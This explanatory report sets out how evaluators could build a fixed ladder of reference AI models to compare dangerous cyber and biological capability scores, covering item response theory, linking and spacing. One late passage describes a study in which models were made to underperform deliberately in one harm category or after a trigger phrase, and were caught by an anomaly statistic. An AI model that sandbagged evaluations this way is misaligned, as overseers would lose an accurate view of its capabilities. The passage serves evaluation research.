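# Choosing a ladder of reference models for measuring dangerous AI capabilities

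## What a ladder of reference models is and how it makes results comparable

A ladder of reference models is a small set of AI models, ordered from weak to strong in one dangerous capability, that evaluators keep fixed and run alongside every new model they test. The capability might be breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Each reference model (some sources say "anchor") is one exact version of a model, run under the same conditions every time. Because the references stay the same, evaluators can use their scores to judge how hard a given collection of tests is and to put results from different collections on one scale. Government institutes already compare new models with older ones in roughly this way. As of December 2026, though, no official body appears to have published a fixed ladder, so the case for one relies heavily on educational testing,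 where the method comes from.

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno calls a skill a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By that test, the ability to find exploitable software flaws is dangerous if the lack of it was holding attackers back.

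### Two scores that nobody can compare

Suppose two developers test their newest models for skill at cyberattack. The first reports that its model solved 40% of the tasks, and the second reports 65%. Each developer used its own set of tasks and won't show it to the other. We can't tell from the two percentages whether the second model is stronger or was given easier tasks.

There is some reason to distrust expert judgments of which task set is harder, even though it would be easy to have experts read both sets and compare them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran 22 language models on a set of graduate-level science questions and estimated how hard each question was for them. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of that work, reports that these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had supplied.

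The alternative is to run the same models on both sets. In this invented example there are three of them:

| Model | First developer's tasks | Second developer's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reference | 12% | 38% |
| Middle reference | 27% | 62% |
| Strong reference | 50% | 82% |
| First developer's new model | 40% | not run |
| Second developer's new model | not run | 65% |

All three references do far better on the second developer's tasks, so those tasks are easier. The first developer's model scores well above the middle reference, while the second developer's model scores only slightly above it, so the first model is probably stronger despite its lower score.

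The three reference models score 26, 35 and 32 percentage points higher on the easier second set, but their odds of success (successes divided by failures) all rise by about the same factor, 4.5. If that factor also holds for the new models, the first developer's model would score about 75% on the second set, and the other developer's model would score about 29% on the first.

These comparisons assume that evaluators elicited each model's abilities equally well. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, agent software and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out a model's full capability, and differences in it change scores even when the model and tasks are the same. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, gives an example in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its report on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.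 CAISI used a prompt from the developer for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software engineering benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, agent software and token budget. So even two scores on the same tasks may not be comparable, and a poorly elicited reference model will make a task set look harder than it is.

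### The one-parameter model

The constant factor in the odds comes from the formula that generated the table. It belongs to item response theory, the branch of educational measurement that places test-takers and questions on the same line. CAISI uses its simplest version:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a given AI model solves a given task. θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, both measured on the same numerical scale, called the capability scale. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718.

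When capability equals difficulty, the gap is 0 and p = 1/(1 + 1) = 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 1/(1 + 0.135), or 88%. When difficulty exceeds capability, the gap is negative and, by symmetry, p is 27% at −1 and 12% at −2.

Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − δ. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, measured in logits. Each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A rise from 50% to 73% is one logit, and so is a rise from 88% to 95%, which makes percentages misleading near the ends of the range. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that a rise in average score from 98% to 100% does not reflect the same underlying gain as one from 50% to 52%. They add that changing the mix of questions moves the average even if the model's ability stays the same.

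Two subtractions make a ladder possible. If we subtract one model's equation from another's on the same task, the difficulty δ cancels, leaving the difference between the two models' capabilities. The gap between two references should therefore be the same on any task set. Subtracting the equations for one model on two tasks cancels its capability θ and gives the difference in difficulty between the tasks. In the table that difference is 1.5 logits, whichever of the three references we use to calculate it.

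The zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every θ and every δ changes no prediction, because the formula contains only their difference. If two evaluators each fit the model to their own results, their scales will therefore have unrelated zeros. Putting both sets of results on one scale is called linking.

The one-parameter model assumes every task separates strong AI models from weak ones equally well, so two AI models that solve the same number of tasks from one set get the same θ, no matter which tasks they solved. Li and colleagues fit a three-parameter version, which also estimates how sharply each question separates AI models and how often a weak one gets it right by luck. Two of their AI models each answered 83.3% of a commonsense reasoning benchmark correctly, but their ability scores were 1.2 and 0.6 because the first did better on the harder questions. CAISI says it prefers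 the one-parameter model for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. The one-parameter model also suits a small ladder, because a handful of reference models supplies too little data to estimate three parameters for every task.

The invented table also makes the method look simpler than it is, because every task within a set has the same difficulty. Real sets mix easy and hard tasks, so evaluators have to fit the statistical model to results task by task instead of converting overall percentages directly. With either approach, references that score near zero or near full marks add little information, because models of quite different capability get similar scores there.

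### Shared questions or shared test-takers

Linking two tests requires something common to both. In education, as Li and colleagues explain, this is usually either a block of questions that appears in both tests or a group of people who take both. Shared questions work because their difficulty should be the same in both tests, so any apparent change must come from the scales. Shared test-takers work the same way because their ability should be the same in both tests. Textbooks call this second method common-person linking, and a ladder is an instance of it, with AI models as the persons.

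If each developer in the example sets the difficulty of its own tasks to zero, the references sit at −2, −1 and 0 on the first scale and at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the second. Each reference is 1.5 higher on the second scale, so subtracting 1.5 from everything on that scale lines the two up. The first developer's new model is at −0.41, and the second developer's is at 0.62, which becomes −0.88 after the subtraction. The first model therefore leads by roughly half a logit, which means its odds of success on any given task are about 1.6 times the second model's. One reference is enough to calculate the shift, and the other two check it. If the three references had shifted by 1.5, 1.4 and 0.2, something would be wrong with a run, or with the assumption that both sets of tasks test the same thing.

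Li and colleagues used common-person linking in a far larger calibration than any ladder will involve. Estimating the difficulty of thousands of benchmark questions at once took too much computation, so they split each benchmark into pieces and fitted each piece separately. They divided the 5,600 questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday inference, into 50 pieces, each with its own scale. Because all 3,467 models in the calibration had answered every question, they could shift and stretch each piece's scale until the average and spread of the models' abilities matched across all 50.

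They argue that the method suits AI models better than people, because hardly any group of people can answer every question, whereas models do not tire or improve with practice. That seems right, and it applies to a ladder too. The robustness they report may not carry over, because it came from thousands of shared test-takers on public benchmarks of commonsense, science and mathematics, while a ladder would have a few models and far more expensive tasks. The method also fitted newer models less well. When they calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and then tested later ones, the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.08–0.12 to 0.13–0.16.

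The practical reason to link results through shared reference models is that each evaluator can keep its tasks secret and publish only how the references did. Linking through shared questions would require evaluators to give each other actual cyberattack or weapons tasks, and every copy could leak into training data. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments, withheld the questions from a chemistry benchmark for this reason. It developed the benchmark with CAISI, which was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

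### The scale in official use

CAISI already publishes results on a scale of this kind, and the research group Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model with downloadable weights, CAISI (2026) fitted the one-parameter formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered five equally weighted domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

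CAISI reports the results in points, like chess ratings. In its later reports, an increase of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, so one logit is 400/2.303, or about 174 points. The last three columns below use that conversion.

| Model | CAISI score | Logits above DeepSeek | Odds relative to DeepSeek | Chance on a task DeepSeek solves half the time |
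|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 2.65 | 14 | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 1.15 | 3.1 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | −0.29 | 0.75 | 43% |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. If the errors are independent, the 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek is uncertain by about 40 points either way, which corresponds to a factor of 11 to 18 in the odds. The 51-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini is uncertain by about 54 points, so their order is not settled.

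These numbers combine results from five domains, and a model can rank differently in each. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also fitted a separate scale to cyber results alone. GLM-5.2 was close to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall, but its nearest match on the cyber scale was Opus 4.6 (February 2026). A ladder for measuring cyberattack capability should therefore rank its reference models by their results on cyber tasks, not by their overall scores.

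Even a single domain may be too broad for one placement on the ladder. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks, but to the older Opus 4.5 on its other kind of cyber test. The gap was wider for DeepSeek V4. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's suite, which includes non-public tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Linking corrects for differences in difficulty between task sets, but not for differences in what they measure or in how much of them a model saw in training. Shared reference models can still reveal such disagreements, which would be hidden if each test reported only a percentage.

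NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Claims about a dangerous capability are nearly always about the wider population, so they need wider margins of error. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed a new Chinese model on the cyber scale using just one benchmark of 41 tasks, and gave it a larger confidence interval than any other model on the chart.

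### Relative position and absolute risk

A model's place on the ladder shows which reference models it is stronger or weaker than. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so no score means "dangerous" by itself. CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260, but adding a thousand points to every model's score would describe the same test results. To say how much harm a new model makes possible, evaluators have to know how much harm the nearby reference models make possible, and that knowledge comes from other work.

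UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated cyberattack against a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. They also noted that the simulation lacked, among other things, active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. With those caveats, Kimi K3's position on the cyber scale would give some indication of what a model at that level can do, and a later model that scored well above it would warrant at least as much concern.

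Biology is harder because a good test score is further removed from actual harm. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-step procedure. A reference model would mean something very different depending on which of these results was attached to it. Musheno also uses a ladder to describe the problem, but his represents the expertise, money, materials and access that a particular actor already has, with AI supplying some of the missing rungs. On that account, the same model poses different risks when used by a novice and by a state laboratory, even though its position among the reference models doesn't change.

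Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Evaluators have not yet settled on a way to measure it. NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as a first public draft on November 24, with comments open until February 22. Uplift trials need human participants and sometimes laboratories, so evaluators are unlikely to repeat them for every release. They could instead run trials on a few reference models and use the ladder to judge which new models score close to them. The trial results would still become outdated. For example, if companies patch the kinds of flaws that a cyber reference model exploits, that model becomes less dangerous even though its score on the ladder stays the same.

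## Which range of capability the ladder has to cover

Evaluators use a ladder to answer practical questions about a new model, such as which safeguards it needs before release or whether an expensive laboratory trial is worth running, so they should choose references at capability levels that help answer those questions. Tracking progress over several years requires references across a wide range of capability, while a single release decision depends mostly on references near the level at which the decision would change. In both cases, the lowest reference should be a model that experts agree adds little to what an attacker can already do, and the highest should be the strongest model evaluators can test.

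### The bottom

Developers disagree about what counts as already available. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a research group that tests AI models, includes several baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Microsoft rates a model as low risk if it doesn't answer questions about building and delivering weapons, or answers only with information already public.

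The European Union's code for developers of the most advanced models uses a much later baseline. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) exempts a model from the code's security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. This baseline rises whenever someone releases a stronger downloadable model. For cyber capabilities, it probably rose in June 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

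A fixed baseline works better for the bottom of a ladder, because the lowest reference has to stay the same for years. Evaluators could still mark where the best downloadable model falls on the capability scale and update that mark as needed. A new model's distance above the mark would show how much it adds to what attackers can now get for free.

The weakest reference model shouldn't be too weak, though. A language model from 2021 would fail almost every task in a modern cyber benchmark, so we could learn almost nothing from its score about how hard the tasks were. The most useful choice is the strongest model that experts still agree helps users little. In biology, one candidate is a model tested in a laboratory trial that found no significant benefit, like the 153-person trial that CSIS cites, although a trial of that size could miss a moderate effect.

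### Levels on either side of a threshold

Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contain capability thresholds, the levels at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. These are three companies' thresholds for biological and similar weapons, as of December 2025:

| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons | Substantially helps moderately resourced state programs |
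| OpenAI | Meaningfully helps novices create known threats | Enables experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or completes the whole process without a human |
| Microsoft | Meaningfully helps a medium-skilled person with a known threat, or an expert with a new one | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |

The lower thresholds are more similar than their wording suggests. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background in a relevant field, which is roughly what Microsoft means by "medium-skilled". One pair of reference models might therefore work for all three companies' lower thresholds. The upper thresholds differ more, and a model could plausibly reach one well before another.

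None of these definitions gives a position on the capability scale, but evaluators can bracket the threshold with one reference model that its developer judged to fall short and another that may have reached it. OpenAI's past judgments nearly provide such a pair for biology. OpenAI rated o1-preview as "medium" risk because it could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats. The company later described models like deep research, its tool for long research tasks, as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices.

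METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, provides the other side of the bracket. It notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took precautions because their models might have reached the biological threshold. The policy presumes that a new model with similar results on biology benchmarks has reached the threshold, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, suggests otherwise. However, the three developers could not rule the capability out but did not confirm it either, so the real threshold may lie above all three models.

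The threshold is easier to place for cyber, at least in METR's sample policy, which defines it as the ability to solve, half the time, offensive security challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A 50% success rate means that capability equals difficulty, so evaluators can place the threshold on the scale by estimating the difficulty of a set of eight-hour challenges. They then need reference models on either side of that point, and don't have to rely on anyone's judgment about which models are dangerous, although the choice of eight hours is still a judgment.

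### The top

Samwald and colleagues require measurable risk tiers for the main hazards, including at least one that the model in question has not reached. If that model is the strongest in the world, every reference model must also fall below that tier, so evaluators have to estimate how far away it is.

That makes the choice of top reference important, and getting a fair score from it requires the developer's cooperation. For its July 2026 assessment, CAISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards turned off, because refusals would have lowered their scores. An evaluator with access only to the public versions, which have those safeguards on, would score the three models too low and so overestimate how a new model compares with them. CAISI left in place the safeguards trained into the models themselves, so even its scores could be too low.

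There may also be no single strongest model. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On CTF-Archive, a collection of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview scored 66%, a gap that could be noise. Mythos Preview looks like the better top reference for exploit development, but the puzzle scores give no clear reason to prefer it. Including both models is safer if the budget allows.

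### Even spacing or crowding around a threshold

Suppose evaluators can use only five references over a range of 800 points on CAISI's scale, and they think the important threshold is at 500. Even spacing would put the references at 0, 200, 400, 600 and 800. Crowding them around the threshold might put them at 0, 450, 500, 550 and 800.

The crowded version shows more precisely how a model near 500 compares with known models, but it loses most of the detail below 450, where a single gap between references covers more than a tenfold difference in odds. A model halfway across that gap has no close comparison, so the ladder gives less early warning. Measurement uncertainty also limits how closely references can usefully be spaced. The difference between two well-tested models on CAISI's scale can be uncertain by about 40 points, so evaluators could only just tell apart references 50 points apart.

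Spacing the reference models evenly makes the ladder somewhat less precise at the threshold but more useful if the threshold moves. All twelve companies in METR's comparison provide for updating their policies. OpenAI has already dropped the "medium" level it applied to o1-preview, leaving only "high" and "critical" in the second version of its framework. A ladder with most of its models near "medium" would now be most precise at a level where OpenAI makes no decision.

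A reasonable compromise is to put one reference on each side of every threshold, far enough apart that their order is clear, and to spread the rest evenly. Crowding references around a threshold makes more sense when the law fixes the threshold, or when its position comes from measured task difficulty, as in the eight-hour cyber example.

### Decisions tied to named models

Some policies, at least in draft, already tie a developer's obligations to particular models. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. Its "general capability threshold" is a set of scores on ordinary benchmarks, which the developer fills in. The template lists the scores of named models beside each blank. For SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, they are 42.6% for o1, 39.0% for GPT-4o and 28.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

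A second table, of "pre-hazard thresholds", does the same for each hazard. On BioLP-Bench, a test of understanding laboratory protocols, the comparison scores are 38.4% for the average expert, 33% for o1 and 20% for GPT-4o. A developer using the template can rely on tests that take little effort to run only while its model scores below every number in both tables and has no special training on chemical or biological data. Once either condition fails, more thorough evaluations and safeguards take effect immediately.

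The template's named models help a developer choose its numbers, but the obligations depend on benchmark scores. If a harder test replaced SimpleQA, the old cutoff would mean nothing until the named models had been scored on the new test. With a ladder, the developer could define the threshold as a position relative to the references and keep that definition when the test changes.

The EU code goes further, because there the comparison with another model is itself the rule. It came out on July 10, 2025, and is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They may treat an existing model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if it meets these conditions:

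- The model was on the market before the code's safety chapter came out, or it has completed the code's full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable and its report delivered to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for others only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
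- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
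- No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

Developers must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for what they don't know about the reference. In return, they can skip independent external evaluation for that risk. They also don't have to give outside researchers free access to the model for post-release monitoring or publish a summary of its safety report. If the new model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, they can also skip the six-monthly updates to the report. When a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or take on all the duties it had been exempt from.

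The benchmark condition is stricter than it first appears because it applies to all the benchmarks. If a new model is exactly as capable as the reference, it has about a 50% chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark, so with five benchmarks it would score no higher on all of them only about 3% of the time. In practice, whether such a model meets the condition depends almost entirely on how large an error counts as "negligible", which the code doesn't quantify. A combined estimate on a capability scale, with a stated confidence interval, would be a better basis for the same rule.

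A "safe" reference model can also be highly capable. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, early enough to meet the market-date condition, and is one of the models that mark the dangerous biological tier in METR's sample policy. The two uses are compatible because the code is about the risk that remains after safeguards, while the tier is about capability. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a safe reference model under the code belongs at the bottom of a ladder. A shared government ladder might also be of limited use under the code, since a developer would rarely know enough about a competitor's closed model to use it as a reference.

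### One ladder or several

So far each ladder has covered one hazard. A single general ladder would be much cheaper, and there is decent evidence that it would often rank models correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, fits models and benchmarks on a single general scale. When Epoch AI compared its benchmarks with the index, the median correlation was 0.90 and the lowest was 0.46. The median is high partly because the benchmarks are inputs to the index. But the median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was still around 0.7 or 0.8, whether or not they belonged to the same category.

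A general ladder can also draw on more data. For GLM-5.2, CAISI had 15 benchmarks for the overall scale but only four for cyber, two of them older. The shortage is likely to be worse in biology, where useful tests may require experts or laboratories. Under METR's template, a developer can sometimes argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing the model's general capabilities with those of a model already evaluated.

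These correlations come from models of very different strength. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations even on benchmarks where current models diverge. Suppose general and hazard scores each have a standard deviation of 2 logits across all models, with a correlation of 0.90. If evaluators look only at models whose general scores have a standard deviation of half a logit, and hazard scores scatter just as widely around the trend, the correlation falls to 0.46. A model's hazard score would typically differ from the value predicted by its general score by about 0.9 logits, a factor of 2.4 in the odds.

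GLM-5.2, for example, matched GPT-5.2 overall but matched Opus 4.6 in cyber. It was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software engineering benchmark. If a cyber threshold lay between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, a general ladder would wrongly place GLM-5.2 below it. The EU code's security exemption has the same problem, because it refers to a model's "capabilities" without specifying which ones. A model could be weaker than GLM-5.2 overall and still be better at biology.

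It is less clear how many separate dimensions there are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for them with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the variation between models. The analysis found one large component and a second that was only borderline significant when compared with random data. The second described models that were good at agentic tasks (long tasks done with tools) but bad at vision and mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two earlier studies, both from 2023, in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors and Ilic found only one.

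In 2026 outside researchers extended Epoch's index to four scales: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. The four scales predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. Multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge fell on the science scale, while long software tasks fell on the agentic one, which suggests that biology and cyber need separate ladders. But the researchers included human test-takers, whose strengths differ sharply from those of AI models, so some of the improvement may come from separating people from machines. They also had only 6% of the possible scores, and needed assumptions about how humans rank and how models improve between releases to arrive at one set of scales. A ladder would avoid much of this missing data, because evaluators can run every reference model on every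 task set.

A general ladder is good enough for screening models that are far below every threshold, as long as their training was ordinary. Special training on biological data could make a model more dangerous than others with the same general score, which is presumably why METR's template rules it out. If developers filter hazardous chemical and biological material out of the training data, as METR's sample policy recommends, and the filtering works, a general ladder will overstate the model's biological capability. In both cases, and for any model close to a threshold, evaluators need a ladder for the specific hazard.

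Evaluators could build a separate ladder for each hazard from mostly the same reference models. They would run the shared pool on each hazard's tasks and order the models separately for each hazard. They would still have to add a few models for particular hazards, since the two models that bracket the biological threshold may both fall far below the cyber threshold.

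## How many reference models to use and how far apart

For each hazard, evaluators need at least three reference models, and five is better if the budget allows. Neighbouring references should be no more than about 480 points apart on CAISI's scale, and preferably 240 to 300. No published study appears to have tested these numbers on a ladder for dangerous capabilities. The numbers follow from the arithmetic of the one-parameter model, with some support from studies of preference tests, ordinary benchmarks and simulated data.

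### What each added reference makes possible

One reference model is enough to set the zero point of the scale, as in the invented example at the start. But if that model is unusually good at one evaluator's kind of task, every comparison between the two evaluators will be wrong by the same amount, and they won't be able to detect the error from the results.

Two references also fix the size of the unit. The one-parameter model doesn't strictly need this, because it assumes all tasks separate models equally well, which is only roughly true. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of 192 language models with co-authors at UK AISI, estimated each question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks. The practical effect can still be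 small. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used results from 189 language models on 31,554 multiple-choice questions to predict held-out answers. The one-parameter model predicted 80.9% of them correctly, and a version with discrimination predicted 81.6%.

Discrimination matters more when one evaluator's whole task set separates models less sharply than another's. Suppose two references are 2.0 logits apart on one set and 1.4 apart on the other. Each logit on the second scale then equals 2.0/1.4, or 1.43, logits on the first, so evaluators have to multiply the second scale by 1.43 before they shift it. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) explains that in a statistical model with discrimination, the location and scale of capability are both arbitrary until some constraint fixes them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fixes both by setting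 the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Its appendix also tries fixing the capabilities of two models, as Epoch AI now does for its public index.

References that set the unit should be far apart. If each reference's position has a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 0.2 logits on each scale, the stretching factor is uncertain by about 40% when the two references are 1 logit apart, but only about 7% when they are 5.5 logits apart.

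With a third reference, evaluators can check the link between the two scales. Suppose the references are at 0, 2 and 4 on one scale and at 0, 1 and 4 on the other. The outer two imply that the middle one should be at 2 on the second scale, not 1. The middle reference may have done badly on the second scale's tasks, the scale may bend because its harder tasks separate models more sharply than its easier ones, or one of the outer references may be off. With only three models, evaluators can't tell which explanation is right. With four, they can often identify the faulty reference, because the other three will fall on a line.

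With five references, evaluators can lose one and still identify a reference whose results don't fit the others. If they start with three and a developer withdraws one, the remaining two still set the scale's zero and unit, but evaluators can no longer check either.

Educational testing has a routine for finding bad anchors. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) fits a provisional link, removes the worst-fitting 10% of anchors, refits the link, and repeats this up to five times. Its anchors are test questions, and there are enough of them to drop some. A five-model ladder is too small for this, because 10% of it is less than one model. Evaluators with so few references should instead leave out each one in turn and measure how far the placements of other models move. In a study with a panel of nine, removing any one model moved placements by at most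 0.082 logits, about 14 CAISI points.

A misbehaving reference model may also have an odd pattern of results, such as failing easy tasks while solving hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a statistic that measures such patterns to catch models they had told to be as cautious as possible, but only in one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. They caught at least 80% of these runs while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. The method requires good estimates of how hard each task is, and theirs came from well over a hundred models.

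### Deriving the spacing

In the one-parameter model, each attempt at a task gives p(1 − p) units of information, where p is the chance of success. The standard error of an AI model's position is one over the square root of the total information from its attempts. A hundred tasks with a 50% chance of success give 25 units, so the standard error is 0.2 logits. With a 95% chance of success, they give 4.75 units and the standard error is 0.46 logits.

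| Chance of success | Information per attempt | Attempts that equal one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 |

The same formula applies to estimates of task difficulty, so a reference model that solves a task 95% of the time adds little to the estimate for that task. There is no sharp cutoff, but success rates of 20% to 80% are a reasonable range, because even at its edges an attempt yields 64% of the maximum information.

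A model has an 80% chance of success when its capability exceeds a task's difficulty by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39 logits, and a 20% chance when it falls short by the same amount. Each reference model is therefore informative about tasks within 1.39 logits of its own capability, a band 2.77 logits wide.

Suppose the tasks range over 8.3 logits of difficulty. This is a wide range, since a model with a 50% chance of solving the hardest task would fail the easiest about once in 4,000 attempts. Three adjacent bands of 2.77 logits cover it. If the easiest task is at 0, the reference models should be at the middle of the bands, at 1.39, 4.16 and 6.93, which puts them 2.77 logits apart. Every task then has at least one informative reference.

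With only one informative reference per task, a single strange result can badly distort a difficulty estimate. Evaluators can get two per task by halving the spacing to 1.39 logits and putting references at both ends of the range. A task between two neighbours is then within 1.39 logits of both. This takes seven models, at 0, 1.39, 2.77, 4.16, 5.55, 6.93 and 8.32. In theory, six models could be enough if they were placed in pairs at the smaller ladder's three positions, but the two models in each pair would have to match exactly.

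For a range of R logits, then, evaluators need R/2.77 references, rounded up, for one per task. For two per task they need R/1.39, rounded up, plus one. One logit is about 174 CAISI points, which gives:

| | One informative reference per task | Two per task |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing in logits | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| Spacing in CAISI points | 482 | 241 |
| References for 8.3 logits (about 1,445 points) | 3 | 7 |
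| References for 4.6 logits (800 points) | 2 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's May evaluation, which is close to the largest gap there should be between neighbouring models. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points above DeepSeek and 261 below GPT-5.5, so adding it would bring the spacing close to that of the denser version.

The 482-point spacing leaves no room for error. If the middle of three references turned out to be 100 points stronger than planned, a 100-point range of difficulty would have no informative reference. Evaluators should plan for smaller gaps because real models rarely have exactly the capability they want.

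Tasks with high discrimination are another reason for closer spacing. In the extreme case, every model above some level solves a task and every model below it fails. We can then tell only that the task's difficulty lies between the strongest reference that failed and the weakest that succeeded, which leaves an uncertainty of 482 points on the three-model ladder and 241 on the seven-model one.

### Evidence from preference tests

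The most detailed evidence on where to put reference models comes from tests in which one AI model judges which of two answers is better. Comparing every pair of models takes many judgments, so popular benchmarks compare each model with a single reference model, called the anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of anchor matters. They took 22 models and 750 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, a mix of difficult real-world questions and creative writing, and had five AI judges compare the answers of every pair, for a total of 866,250 judgments. They then rebuilt the ranking using only the comparisons with one anchor, and repeated this with each of the 22 models as the anchor.

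They scored agreement with the full ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, at .957, and the worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, at .818. With 22 models, those scores mean that 5 and 21 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order. The weak Llama 4 Maverick did almost as badly as o3, at .827. o3 was also the worst anchor with four other judges, and with one of them it scored only .662. Agreement with human preferences also depended on the anchor, ranging from .581 down to .324, again for o3.

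The explanation is the same as for hazard tests that are too easy or too hard. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't be used to rank the other models against each other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. By this measure o3 Mini was the best anchor, with 61% of comparisons informative on average, compared with 45% for o3. Informativeness isn't a perfect guide, though. Gemma produced the most accurate ranking with 58% of comparisons informative, and differences in informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation in accuracy between anchors.

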